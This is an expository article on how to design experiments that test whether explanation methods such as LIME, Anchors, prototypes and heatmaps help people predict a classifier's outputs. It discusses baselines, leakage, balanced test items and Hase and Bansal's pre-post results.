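# Pre-post and held-out example designs for measuring how much explanations improve human prediction of AI models

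## Predicting a model's outputs as a test of its explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or film reviews into positive and negative. The class it assigns to an input is called its output, or prediction. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples, and many are neural networks, which have so many adjustable numbers that nobody can tell from them why an input received a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for explaining these outputs. To test whether the explanations help people, some researchers run experiments in which participants study a model's outputs together with the explanations, then try to predict its outputs on other inputs. A model's simulatability is the degree to which a person can predict its outputs on new inputs.

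Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to label one-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. It labeled about 81% of reviews outside its training data correctly. It labeled one excerpt, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two," as positive. Most readers would say the reviewer disliked the film, so it is natural to want an explanation for the network's label.

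### Four kinds of explanation

To explain a prediction, according to Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is to present text or images that give a person a qualitative understanding of how the parts of an input (words in a text, patches in a photograph) relate to the output. Their own method, LIME, produces a short list of words with a number beside each. It deletes random subsets of words from the review, runs the classifier on every mutilated copy, and fits a simple additive formula that reproduces the classifier's outputs from the words that remain. Copies close to the original review count for more in the fit. In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is

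$$g^{*}_{x}=\arg\min_{g}\,\bigl[\,L_{x}(f,g)+C(g)\,\bigr]$$

where *f* is the classifier, *g* is a candidate formula, the term $L_{x}$ measures how badly *g* imitates *f* on inputs close to *x*, and *C* penalises complicated formulas. For text, *C* amounts to a cap on the number of words.

Hase and Bansal set the cap at five. For the review above, LIME gave "sucks" a weight of −0.23 and gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights that, together with the formula's constant term, added up to 1.04. A person who sees those numbers learns that "sucks" counted against the film, but far too little to change the output.

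An Anchor is a rule instead of a list of weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a small set of words whose presence all but settles the output, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. They keep the candidate words, swap the others for random words of the same part of speech, and check how often the output stays the same. A set of words *A* that occurs in the review *x* is an anchor if

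$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z|A)}\left[\mathbb{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right]\ \ge\ \tau$$

that is, if the share of such variants *z* with the same output as *x* is at least τ, which they set at 0.95. In "This movie is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" together suffice for a positive output. For another excerpt in Hase and Bansal's collection, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events," the Anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Nothing follows from that rule for a review without the word, and Ribeiro and his co-authors count this as a virtue, since a user knows exactly where the rule applies. LIME's weights come with no such boundary. Someone who sees a positive weight on "not" in "not bad" may expect "not" to help in other sentences too, and in "not good" it does the opposite.

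Prototypes explain an output by pointing to a similar past case. In Hase and Bansal's version, a neural network turns each review into a point in an abstract space, compares it with 40 stored reference points per class, and assigns the class of the nearest one. For "Pretty much sucks", the nearest case was "Murders by Numbers isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget," and the words that contributed most to the match were "but" and "funny". This comparison produces the output, so the prototype method is itself a classifier, about as accurate as the ordinary network, whereas LIME and Anchor can be applied to any existing classifier without using its internal workings.

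The usual explanation for an image model's output is a heatmap, or attribution map, which scores each region of the picture for its influence on the output and shows the scores as colours over the picture. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), tested heatmaps on networks including one that told huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass, rather than by the animal. Bright colour on the snow quickly reveals this. But although a heatmap shows where the influential region is, it doesn't show what about that region mattered. If the colour falls on an animal's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the output depended on the ear's pointed shape, its narrowness or something else.

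### From plausible explanations to prediction tests

Explanations of this kind can be very persuasive. Ribeiro and his co-authors applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class. Despite its high test accuracy, the classifier would be useless on text from elsewhere. However, one striking case does not show that the method helps people understand models in general, and for a long time the field had no agreed way to test whether it did. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that evaluation rested largely on the notion that "you'll know it when you see it".

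Their case for a stricter test starts from why people want explanations. Engineers can measure a classifier's accuracy, but they cannot list every condition for using it safely or fairly, and for a complex task they cannot run every input on which it might fail. Explanations are supposed to help with these gaps. If they do, a person who understands an explanation should be better at predicting what the model will do in untested cases, and an experimenter can score those predictions.

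Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part and what task they do. The most direct and most expensive test has experts use the explanations in their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses. At the other extreme, a formal proxy, such as the number of features an explanation uses, requires no people. Between these are simplified tasks for ordinary people, two of which involve prediction.

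In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input whose output they have not seen. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people see the explanation of that input while they answer. Later experimenters often removed the explanation because many explanations reveal the output. Hase and Bansal's LIME display, for example, included the predicted output.

In counterfactual simulation, people see an input and the model's output for it, then reason about a change. The original version asked what change to the input would produce a different output, though Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed for "related variants". In Hase and Bansal's variant, the experimenter supplies the altered input and the participant predicts the output, which makes the task easier to score and to run with many participants. The term refers to this variant below. For the review above, the altered text was "Mostly just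 bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." (An algorithm made the edits, so the grammar is odd.) A participant with the LIME weights could reason that "funny" and "moment" were still there and that "bothers" has much the same effect as "sucks", and so correctly predict positive again. More recently, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the task to language models that answer questions, with an altered question in place of an altered review.

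Before Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, had placed people's ability to predict a model "at the core of interpretable machine learning". They pointed to earlier experiments that measured how accurately and how fast people predicted simple models such as rule lists. They also divided the ability into coverage (how often people think they can predict the model), precision (how often they are right when they think so) and effort. The 2017 paper mainly gave the tasks a pair of names and placed them among other kinds of evidence.

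### The view from psychology

Psychologists had arrived at a similar idea about explanations between people, namely that they help a learner find rules that apply to new cases. Colin and colleagues cite this view in support of their own experiments. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 people pictures of eight robots of two invented types. Body shape, square or round, sorted six of the eight correctly, while a less obvious feature, pointed or flat feet, sorted all of them. Half the participants had to explain why each robot belonged to its type, and the other half had to describe it. The explainers discovered the rule about feet more often, while the describers did better on the details of individual robots. The experimenters also used robots with new foot shapes to separate people who had grasped the rule from people who had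 only noticed particular feet. Tests of AI explanations use new inputs for the same reason.

The robot experiment concerns people who produce explanations, but a user of LIME receives one, so research on received explanations is more relevant. Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014), in *Explanation and inference*, describe an earlier experiment by Bob Rehder in which participants read about a fictitious ant that cannot move in cold weather. Those who also read that thick blood causes the immobility expected other ants with thick blood to be immobile too, and paid very little attention to how similar the ants were otherwise. In Lombrozo and Gwynne's own experiments, every participant had the same facts about a feature's cause and function, but the type of explanation still influenced which new cases they extended the feature to. This effect was clearer for functional explanations than for mechanistic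 ones.

Generalising does not always help. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) had people learn to sort ten vehicles into two categories, in one version with a pattern that two of the vehicles violated. In that version, 52% of participants who explained each vehicle's category while learning failed to sort all ten correctly within the fifteen rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who only said their thoughts aloud. The explainers held on to the pattern, which made them worse at learning the exceptions. A neural network's behaviour probably has many exceptions to any rule short enough to show a person, so it is a serious possibility that an explanation leaves people worse at predicting the model than they were before. The misleading weight on "not" is a small example of how this could happen.

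### The model's output, the true answer and an opinion

Experiments on explanations ask people different kinds of questions, and results from one kind do not transfer to another. For the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", an experimenter can ask people what the model outputs, which is "positive". The experimenter can also ask about the true answer, whether the reviewer liked the film, which on any ordinary reading is no. Or the experimenter can show people the LIME weights and ask for their opinion of them.

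Asking people for the true answer measures how well they do a job with an AI system's help. This matters to a hospital, but a doctor can be right about a patient without being able to predict the system's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore specified that participants should simulate the output "regardless of the true output". The two are easy to confuse in practice because the film-review network's output matches the true answer on about four reviews in five.

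People's opinions of explanations are easy to collect. Doshi-Velez and Kim list a task in which people choose the better of two explanations. Hase and Bansal asked participants "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" and had them answer on a scale from 1 to 7. They found no evidence that the ratings predicted whether a participant would get the model's output right. Their estimates were imprecise, so a link may exist, but high ratings cannot replace a prediction test. The experiments below test simulatability, which concerns only whether people can predict the model's output.

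### Comparing predictions with and without explanations

Suppose a participant studies sixteen film reviews, each with the network's output and LIME weights, and then predicts the output for other reviews. A test review is a held-out example if it was not among the sixteen and appears without weights, so the participant has to apply what they learned from the sixteen.

Readers can learn about the model from sixteen reviews and its outputs, even without any weights. For example, an attentive reader might notice that the model tends to label a review positive when a complaint is followed by "but" and a compliment. The no-explanation baseline is the accuracy people reach after studying the same reviews and outputs without the weights.

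Experimenters can compare the two conditions within or between participants. In a within-participant design, each person makes predictions under both conditions, for example first after studying the reviews alone and again after studying them with weights. A pre-post design is a within-participant design with one test before the explanations and one after. In a between-participants design, one group studies the reviews with weights, a different group studies them without, and the experimenter compares the groups' average accuracy on the same test reviews.

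Suppose the participant who saw the weights predicts 75% of the held-out reviews correctly. Whether the weights helped depends on how the same participant would have scored on the same reviews after studying the sixteen without weights. The explanation gain is five percentage points if that score would have been 70%, but the weights did harm if it would have been 78%. Nobody can observe both scores under identical conditions, because a person can't unsee the weights, and anyone who takes the test twice has had some practice by the second attempt. A pre-post design estimates the missing score from the participant's own earlier score, and a between-participants design estimates it from other people's scores, but either estimate can be wrong. Both designs try to measure the causal effect of the explanations, which is how much better a person predicts the model than the same person would have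 done without them.

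## What a single accuracy figure mixes together

Colin and colleagues ran the same experiment on the image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background and on another that sorted leaves into two plant families. Some participants studied pictures with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, then predicted the classifier's output for new pictures without heatmaps. In the last of three sessions, their predictions were correct 84.1% of the time for the husky-wolf classifier and 82.4% for the leaf classifier. Going by these figures, Grad-CAM explains both classifiers about equally well.

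Other participants studied pictures and outputs without any heatmaps. They scored 62.9% on huskies and wolves and 78.6% on leaves, so the heatmaps added 21.2 points for the animals but only 3.8 for the leaves. With about 30 people per group answering seven questions each, 3.8 points is about eight answers out of 210. Colin and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit from Grad-CAM only for the animals. The leaf classifier was easier to predict from examples alone, which readers could not tell from the 82.4% score with heatmaps.

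### The terms of the sum

One can write the accuracy *A* of people who received explanations as a sum:

$$A = a_{\text{chance}} + a_{\text{prior}} + a_{\text{examples}} + a_{\text{practice}} + a_{\text{attention}} + a_{\text{leakage}} + a_{\text{content}}$$

Chance is the score from blind guessing, 50% if there are two equally common outputs. Prior knowledge adds what people could predict before seeing any of the model's outputs, mostly because they know the right answer and the model is usually right. The examples add whatever people work out from the model's outputs alone. Practice adds the improvement from doing the task repeatedly. Attention can raise the score because a colourful picture may keep people interested for longer, whatever the colours mean. Leakage adds points when an explanation reveals the output without conveying how the model works. The last term, content, is what people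 learn about the model from the explanation, which is usually what researchers want to measure.

This sum divides up an accuracy figure but doesn't explain how people learn. The terms depend on each other, so someone who already predicts 95% of outputs can gain at most five percentage points. Every term except chance can be negative, and the content term is negative when an explanation misleads people.

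*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) measured enough conditions to separate several components of an accuracy figure. The model did visual question answering: given a picture and a question about it, it gave a short answer. Each of 280 online workers saw 50 training pictures and 50 test pictures, all with the same question, such as "What color is the umbrella?" In one task, workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Always guessing "correct" would have scored 58.29%. Workers who got no feedback on the model's behaviour scored 62.66%, and those who got feedback after each training picture scored 13.09 points more, or about 76%. So the model's overall success rate accounts for 58 points, prior knowledge for about four, and examples of the model's behaviour for about 13.

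Explanations did not detectably improve accuracy beyond this. The experimenters tried two kinds of heatmap and a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, without naming them. Had they tested only workers who received both feedback and heatmaps, they would have found an accuracy near 76% and might well have attributed the 18 points above constant guessing to the heatmaps. When they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

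In a harder task, workers predicted the model's exact answer from a thousand possible ones. Accuracy was 21.27% without feedback and 51.11% with it, and again explanations made no significant difference. Several baselines could count as chance here. A random pick is right 0.1% of the time, and always answering "no", the model's most common answer overall, is right 13.4% of the time. Giving the model's most common answer to each question is right 31.43% of the time. A worker who learned only that the model nearly always answers "no" to "Is it raining?" could do well on that question without looking at the pictures. Of the 51.11%, only the 20 or so points above 31.43% require some understanding of how the model's answer depends on the picture.

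An experimenter removes terms from the sum by subtracting the score of people for whom those terms are the same.

| Score subtracted | Terms that cancel | Terms that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | All the others |
| The same people's score before they saw explanations | Chance, prior knowledge, examples | Practice, attention, leakage, content |
| Another group's score after the same examples without explanations | Chance, prior knowledge, examples, practice | Attention, leakage, content |
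| Another group's score after the same examples with a placebo explanation | Chance, prior knowledge, examples, practice, attention | Leakage, content |

A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Colin and colleagues used maps of the eye-catching parts of each picture, which they computed without the classifier. People who studied these maps scored 61.4% on huskies and wolves and 80.2% on leaves. Both scores were within two points of those from the groups without maps, so extra attention probably explains little of Grad-CAM's 21.2-point gain.

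Hiding the explanations during the test removes leakage from every row of the table. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this and also compares groups that are even more closely matched. All participants learned to predict a simulated AI's classifications from time-series plots with heatmaps. Depending on the group, the heatmaps overlapped the part of the plot that actually determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Since everyone trained with heatmaps and nobody had them in the test, the groups differed only in how correct the heatmaps were.

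### Guessing the right answer

Prior knowledge can be a surprisingly large term. Suppose a classifier with two possible outputs is 81% accurate, like the film-review network, and a person who has never seen it recognises the right answer 90% of the time. The person simply gives the right answer as their prediction of the output. The prediction matches the output when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. If the two make their errors independently, then with *m* for the model's accuracy and *h* for the person's, the share of matches is

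$$mh+(1-m)(1-h) = 0.81\times 0.9 + 0.19\times 0.1 = 0.748$$

So this person scores 74.8% on a test of understanding the model while knowing nothing about it. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how much the person's errors overlap with the model's. People and models often get the same difficult cases wrong. The match would be 91% if all the person's errors fell on reviews the model also got wrong, and 71% if none did.

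The remedy is to choose the test items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. With *m* = 0.5 the formula gives

$$0.5h+0.5(1-h)=0.5$$

whatever the value of *h*. Knowing the right answer no longer helps, and neither does answering the opposite on purpose. Hase and Bansal went a step further and used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This also makes the two outputs equally common, so that nobody can gain by always answering "positive". They told participants about the balancing and checked that they had understood it.

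A balanced test still needs a no-explanation baseline. The 50% result holds only if the person knows the right answer equally often on both halves of the test. The person described earlier whose errors all fall on reviews that the model gets wrong would match every output on the half where the model is right and about 53% on the other half, for an average of 76%. Hase and Bansal's participants averaged almost 70% on the balanced forward tests before seeing any explanations. They had already studied sixteen examples with outputs, so they may have learned from those, shared errors with the model, or both.

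Balancing makes the test less like ordinary use. The film-review network makes errors on 19% of reviews, but those reviews make up half of a balanced test. If an explanation raises a person's accuracy by 30 points on the model's errors and does nothing elsewhere, the balanced test shows a gain of 15 points, although the gain on ordinary reviews would be only 5.7. The balanced test may better suit someone who wants to catch errors. Someone who wants to know how well users will predict the system in everyday use needs to weight the two halves by how often each kind of review occurs, which is easy if the experimenter reports the halves separately.

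Chandrasekaran and colleagues partly avoided the problem in another way, by pairing questions with random pictures in the exact-answer task. Earlier research had found that about 79% of such pairs make no sense, like a question about the colour of an umbrella in a picture without one. These questions have no right answer that people could use as their prediction, but the model still answers them.

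### Explanations that give away the output

Colin and colleagues describe a hypothetical heatmap method that encodes only the classifier's prediction, for example by colouring the whole picture red for "wolf" and blue for "husky". Once people notice the code, they can predict every output from the heatmap, but they never learn that the classifier looks at the snow. This useless method gets a perfect score if the experimenter shows the heatmaps during the test, whereas without them its users do no better than people who studied only the pictures. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a subtler version, which lists the important pixels in a different fixed order for each output.

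Real explanation methods can have a milder form of this defect. Many heatmaps and word lists are calculated for one class, usually the one the model predicted. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that such explanations can leak that class, because they may leave out features that support other classes and so make the predicted one look more certain than it is.

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) gives an example in which a neural network labelled a disappointed review of a Steve Martin comedy as positive. The words that contributed most to this output included "funniest" and "hilarious", while "disappointment" was among the strongest words against it. Someone who sees only the favourable words highlighted can predict "positive" at once. They learn something about which words the network used, but they don't have to judge how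 the network weighs those words against "disappointment", which is the difficult part.

In Nguyen's experiment, online workers saw a whole text with ten or twenty words highlighted and guessed the network's output for that text. In a placebo condition, the highlighted words were chosen at random. On film reviews, workers got 52.2% right with random words and between 79.8% and 86.8% with words from four versions of real explanation methods. This comparison is far more informative than the accuracies alone, because workers in both conditions could read the review and saw highlighted words. But the difference of roughly 30 points still combines leakage, where the words give away the output, with content, where they teach workers about the network, and the design can't separate the two. In an additional experiment, Nguyen replaced a growing share of the highlighted words with random ones. Accuracy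 fell as expected, but this doesn't separate the two effects either, since losing either one would lower accuracy.

Sometimes an experimenter can check how much an explanation could leak. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did this for the bar charts of confidence by testing a simple rule that predicted failure whenever the model's confidence in its top answer was low. The rule was 60% accurate, barely above the 58.29% from always guessing "correct", so the charts could leak little.

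Leakage is also common in explanations that people write. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a trained language model in place of a human predictor. The explanation alone gave away the answer about 85% of the time in a collection of human explanations for common-sense questions, and about 97% of the time in one for whether one sentence follows from another. A test that rewards leakage is faulty, but the paper rightly doesn't treat leakage as a fault in the explanations, because it is hard to explain why an answer is right without implying what the answer is.

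The remedy proposed there is to sort the items by whether their explanations leak the answer, calculate the improvement from explanations within each group, and average the two results with equal weight. *Evaluating Explanations* objects that it is unclear how this average solves the problem when trivial explanations leak the answer. The objection seems fair, because the improvement within the leaking group still comes partly from the leak. And when 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% of items determine half of the result. Removing the explanations from the test is simpler, though people then have to remember more.

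### Questions that people may skip

An accuracy figure also depends on which questions people answered. Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors and LIME on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation and later a second. Before the explanations and after each round, they predicted the model's output for ten random new cases. They were told to answer only if they were very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". The experimenters reported how often students answered and how often those answers were right.

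With one Anchor, students answered fewer than half of the questions about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, but they got 100% of those answers right. With one LIME explanation, they got 68.3% of their answers right. The last two columns below are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages. They show the share of all questions that students got right, and what that share would be if they had tossed a coin for each question they skipped.

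| Explanations seen | Questions answered | Right when answering | Right out of all questions | With coin tosses for skipped questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 54% |
| One LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 66% |
| One Anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 72% |
| Two LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 81% |
| Two Anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 73% |

After students see one explanation, Anchors score higher than LIME if skipped questions are filled in with coin tosses, but much lower if they count as wrong. After two explanations, LIME scores higher on every measure. Students could tell when an Anchor applied and skip everything else. A measure that ignores skipped questions will always give a high score to an explanation that covers very few cases but covers them perfectly. Hase and Bansal therefore required a prediction for every input.

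A good argument for Ribeiro and colleagues' approach is that people who confidently mispredict a model can hardly claim to understand it. Knowing the limits of one's understanding is valuable, and a forced answer hides whether people know them. But an experimenter can force an answer and also ask for a confidence rating, as Nguyen did with a five-point scale.

A study can also let people skip a question without labelling the option as a skip. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) proposed VIBI, a method that picks out the key words of a text. Online workers saw only five words from a film review and judged whether the review's sentiment was positive, negative or neutral. Their answers matched the classifier's output 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and 33.8% with LIME's. But the classifier never output "neutral",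 so workers who chose it were in effect skipping the question, and their answer could not match the classifier's.

Nearly half of the answers for LIME were "neutral", against 22% for VIBI. Bang and colleagues attribute this to LIME's tendency to choose words such as "that", "the" and "is". Among the remaining answers, 66% were right for LIME and only 57% for VIBI, which reverses the order. The ranking therefore depends on how "neutral" answers are counted. LIME's higher figure doesn't prove that it is the better method, since workers probably gave a definite answer only when LIME's words happened to be informative.

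### Safeguards in the studies of 2018 and 2019

Bang and colleagues also used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They asked participants for the sentiment of the review because they thought the public would not understand a question about a model's output. As a result, the experiment measured whether five words are enough to guess the true answer. It had no group without explanations, and with three options to choose from, LIME's 33.8% is about what random answering would produce.

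| Study | Test items appear without their explanations | Comparison without real explanations | Balanced by model correctness | Answer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | In one condition only | Yes, groups with and without feedback | No | Yes |
| Nguyen | No | Random words highlighted | Nearly, with results for each outcome | Yes |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Yes | The same students beforehand | No | No |
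| Bang and colleagues | No | None | No, correct outputs only | No, "neutral" allowed |

Hase and Bansal were too harsh on the 2018 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues. They claimed that no earlier evaluation had compared explanations with a baseline of the same examples unexplained, and that the 2018 study had used the same items for explanation and prediction. But its feedback-only groups learned from unexplained examples, which is essentially that baseline, and one of its conditions showed explanations in training and withheld them in the test. That condition produced no significant gain either, so the negative result doesn't depend on whether explanations were visible during the test. Hase and Bansal made a narrower but still important contribution by being the first to combine all four safeguards in one experiment.

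### When one condition is enough

A single accuracy figure is enough if the question is how well people can predict a model, rather than how much the explanations helped. A company that wants operators to anticipate a system's outputs 95% of the time can train them with explanations and then test them. It doesn't need to know how much of their accuracy came from the explanations, as long as the test resembles the job.

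One condition can also be enough to show that explanations work, if people without explanations could plausibly only guess. This requires that people have no useful knowledge of the task and that the examples reveal little by themselves. For this reason, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, chose classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People manage this only about 60% of the time, while the two classifiers were 88% and 90% accurate, so participants bring few preconceptions about what the classifiers look for. Without explanations, participants predicted the simpler classifier's output 53.1% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 50% to 57%. If another group had scored 85% after studying explanations, with none visible in the test, that score would have been enough to show that the explanations had helped, even without a control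 group.

The actual score with explanations was 54.5%. A difference this small has to be measured against a control group, and chance would have been a poor substitute even on this task. Participants without explanations predicted the other classifier, a large language network called BERT, 57.1% of the time, seven points above chance. The formula for predicting a classifier by guessing the right answer gives about 58% for a person who is right 60% of the time, so even weak prior knowledge could account for those seven points.

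Comparing with chance can also make an explanation look less useful than it is. In Nguyen's experiment, the network labelled some positive film reviews negative. When workers saw these reviews with ten random words highlighted, they predicted the output correctly only 35.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance, because in this condition they tended to answer "positive" whatever the output was. With ten words chosen by a method that deletes each word in turn and measures the effect on the output, they were right 78.1% of the time. That is 28 points above chance but almost 43 above the random-word placebo, because the explanations had to correct a wrong expectation.

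## The four-phase test before and after explanations

In their forward test, Hase and Bansal took each participant through four phases. With film reviews, the phases were:

1. The participant reads 16 reviews, each with its true label and the network's output but no explanation.
2. The participant predicts the network's output for 16 or 32 new reviews, depending on how much time they have.
3. The participant returns to the 16 reviews from the first phase, which now come with explanations from one method, such as LIME's word weights.
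4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new reviews as in the second phase.

Participants could not look back at the 16 reviews while making predictions. The measured effect is accuracy in the fourth phase minus accuracy in the second. For example, someone who gets 20 of 32 reviews right before the explanations and 22 after improves from 62.5% to 68.75%, an effect of 6.25 percentage points.

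Both prediction rounds involve the same person, the same 16 learning examples and the same test reviews. The experimenters also gave everyone who worked on film reviews the same ones, whichever explanation method they were testing, so no method could come out ahead because its participants got easier reviews. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that an extra participant adds less information when the answers concern the same few reviews, so the estimates stay rather uncertain.

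None of the 16 explained reviews appears in the test, so participants cannot copy an answer from LIME's display or answer just by remembering what the network did with "Pretty much sucks". They have to infer something general about the network from the 16 examples and apply it to sentences with different words. *ConSim* (2025), a framework in which either a person or a language model makes the predictions, also withholds explanations during the test because they would reveal the model's output.

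The test relies heavily on people's memory. Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned by the time they had to use it. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) argue in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* that people can't see enough examples to learn a model's behaviour this way unless the task is very easy.

### The counterfactual test

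Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test also has one round before the explanations and one after, but no learning phase. Each item shows an input, its true label and the model's output, next to an altered version of the input. The participant has to predict the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, participants see the same items with an explanation of the model's output for the original input, which stays visible while they answer.

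The explanation doesn't reveal the answer directly, because it concerns the original input, whose output the participant already knows. Assuming that the output stays the same doesn't help either, because the experimenters chose alterations that changed it half the time. For each item, a program generated 10,000 variants of the input and picked one at random from those with the output the experimenters needed. In reviews, it replaced a few words, usually five at most, with words that occur in similar contexts. Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write the altered reviews, but they wanted to cover all of the model's possible behavior, including on odd inputs.

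This pre-post design measures something different from the forward test. A participant can do well in the second round by reading an explanation, using it to reason about the altered input, and forgetting both before the next item. A gain therefore means that explaining one output helps people judge a nearby case while they are looking at the explanation. It isn't evidence that they have learned anything they could apply to an input that comes without an explanation.

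Which test matters more depends on the user. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant has one output and perhaps an explanation, and may want to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision. That question closely resembles a counterfactual test item. A bank employee who wants to predict the model's decisions on new applications needs the ability that the forward test measures. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses the two-round counterfactual format to test language models' explanations of their own answers.

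### The participants and the five methods

Besides the film-review network, Hase and Bansal used a network that predicts from a person's census record whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. It was right about 83% of the time. They call the reviews text data and the census records tabular data, since each record is a row in a table.

They tested five explanation methods on each type of data. LIME, Anchor and prototypes work as described earlier. The decision boundary method shows how small a change to the input would flip the output. It generates 10,000 variants of a review, keeps those with the opposite output, and picks the one with the fewest changed words. The participant then sees the review turn into this variant one word at a time, along with the network's score for one class relative to the other at each step. The composite method shows all four explanations together, in the hope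 that they complement each other.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They took the tests in person and were paid $15 an hour. The experimenters excluded two based on a screening test on the procedure and the explanation method, and a third who finished suspiciously fast. Ten of the remaining 29 took a second test with the other type of data and a new explanation method, for a total of 39 user tests. Counting only items that a participant answered in both rounds, these tests yielded 2,166 responses, 1,103 in forward tests and 1,063 in counterfactual tests.

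The 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data type. The experimenters collected at least three full tests for each combination, then assigned the remaining participants to the composite method. Most of the other combinations therefore have data from only three or four people.

### How much the explanations added

The table below divides the same 2,166 responses by type of data (text or tabular) and, separately, by type of test (forward or counterfactual). The first row gives the average accuracy before explanations, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The number after ± is the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The *p*-value, in brackets, is the probability of a change at least that large in either direction if the explanations made no difference.

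| | Text | Tabular | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 (.834) | **+11.25 ± 8.83 (.014)** | +5.70 ± 9.05 (.197) | +5.25 ± 10.59 (.309) |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 (.704) | +5.01 ± 8.58 (.234) | +0.86 ± 10.48 (.869) | +5.66 ± 7.91 (.140) |
| Prototypes | +3.68 ± 9.67 (.421) | +1.68 ± 10.07 (.711) | −2.64 ± 9.59 (.566) | **+9.53 ± 8.55 (.032)** |
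| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 (.756) | +5.27 ± 10.08 (.271) | −0.92 ± 11.87 (.876) | +2.48 ± 11.62 (.667) |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 (.486) | +0.33 ± 10.30 (.952) | −2.07 ± 8.51 (.618) | +7.36 ± 9.38 (.122) |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant at the 5% level. LIME raised accuracy on income records from 70.74% to 81.99%, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test from 63.13% to 72.66%. Even these two benefits could plausibly be anywhere from negligible to very large (for LIME, from about 2 to 20 percentage points).

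Hase and Bansal write that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulatability on tabular data, but the 11.25-point gain is an average over the two tests, and they published no separate figures. The gain may have come mainly from people who had the explanation in front of them. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, a 2022 paper that trains a program to make the predictions in place of people, blurs the distinction between the two tests by listing 81.9% as the accuracy people reached with LIME in forward simulation.

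In the forward test, no method produced a reliable improvement when text and tabular data were combined. Three of the five changes are negative, and the average over all methods, weighted by the number of responses, is −0.1 points. In the counterfactual test, all five changes are positive and the weighted average is 6.1 points. Hase and Bansal suggest that explanations may help only when people see them side by side with the input, but the difficulty of remembering 16 explanations would produce the same pattern. Either way, the forward result is discouraging for the idea that a handful of explanations can teach people how a model behaves, though it doesn't rule out a useful benefit because the margins of error are around ten points. For LIME in the forward test, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.

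LIME's results on text and tabular data may differ because every income record has the same kinds of entries, while most words in a film review don't appear in the next one. A weight a participant has seen in one income record is therefore likely to be relevant to the next. In their slides about the study, Hase and Bansal say that individual words are probably a poor unit for explaining models of text.

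### One item that worked and one that failed

The altered version of "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" was one of the successes. Three of the six participants in the LIME and prototype conditions correctly predicted before the explanations that the output would stay positive, and five did afterwards. The LIME weights and the prototype both supported this answer, since the altered review kept "but" and "funny". The reasoning is sound, but two more correct answers could easily be luck.

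On the other item, no method improved on its participants' earlier accuracy. The network labelled the original review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events," as positive. It labelled the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events," as negative. After seeing explanations, 7 of 13 participants predicted the negative label, about the number expected by chance.

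Here is what the participants had to work with:

- **Anchor** offered its rule about "bittersweet", a word that the altered review doesn't contain.
- **LIME** listed five words with weights below 0.04 in size, next to a constant of 0.91. Three of the five were the words that had changed, but with weights that small nobody would expect the output to flip.
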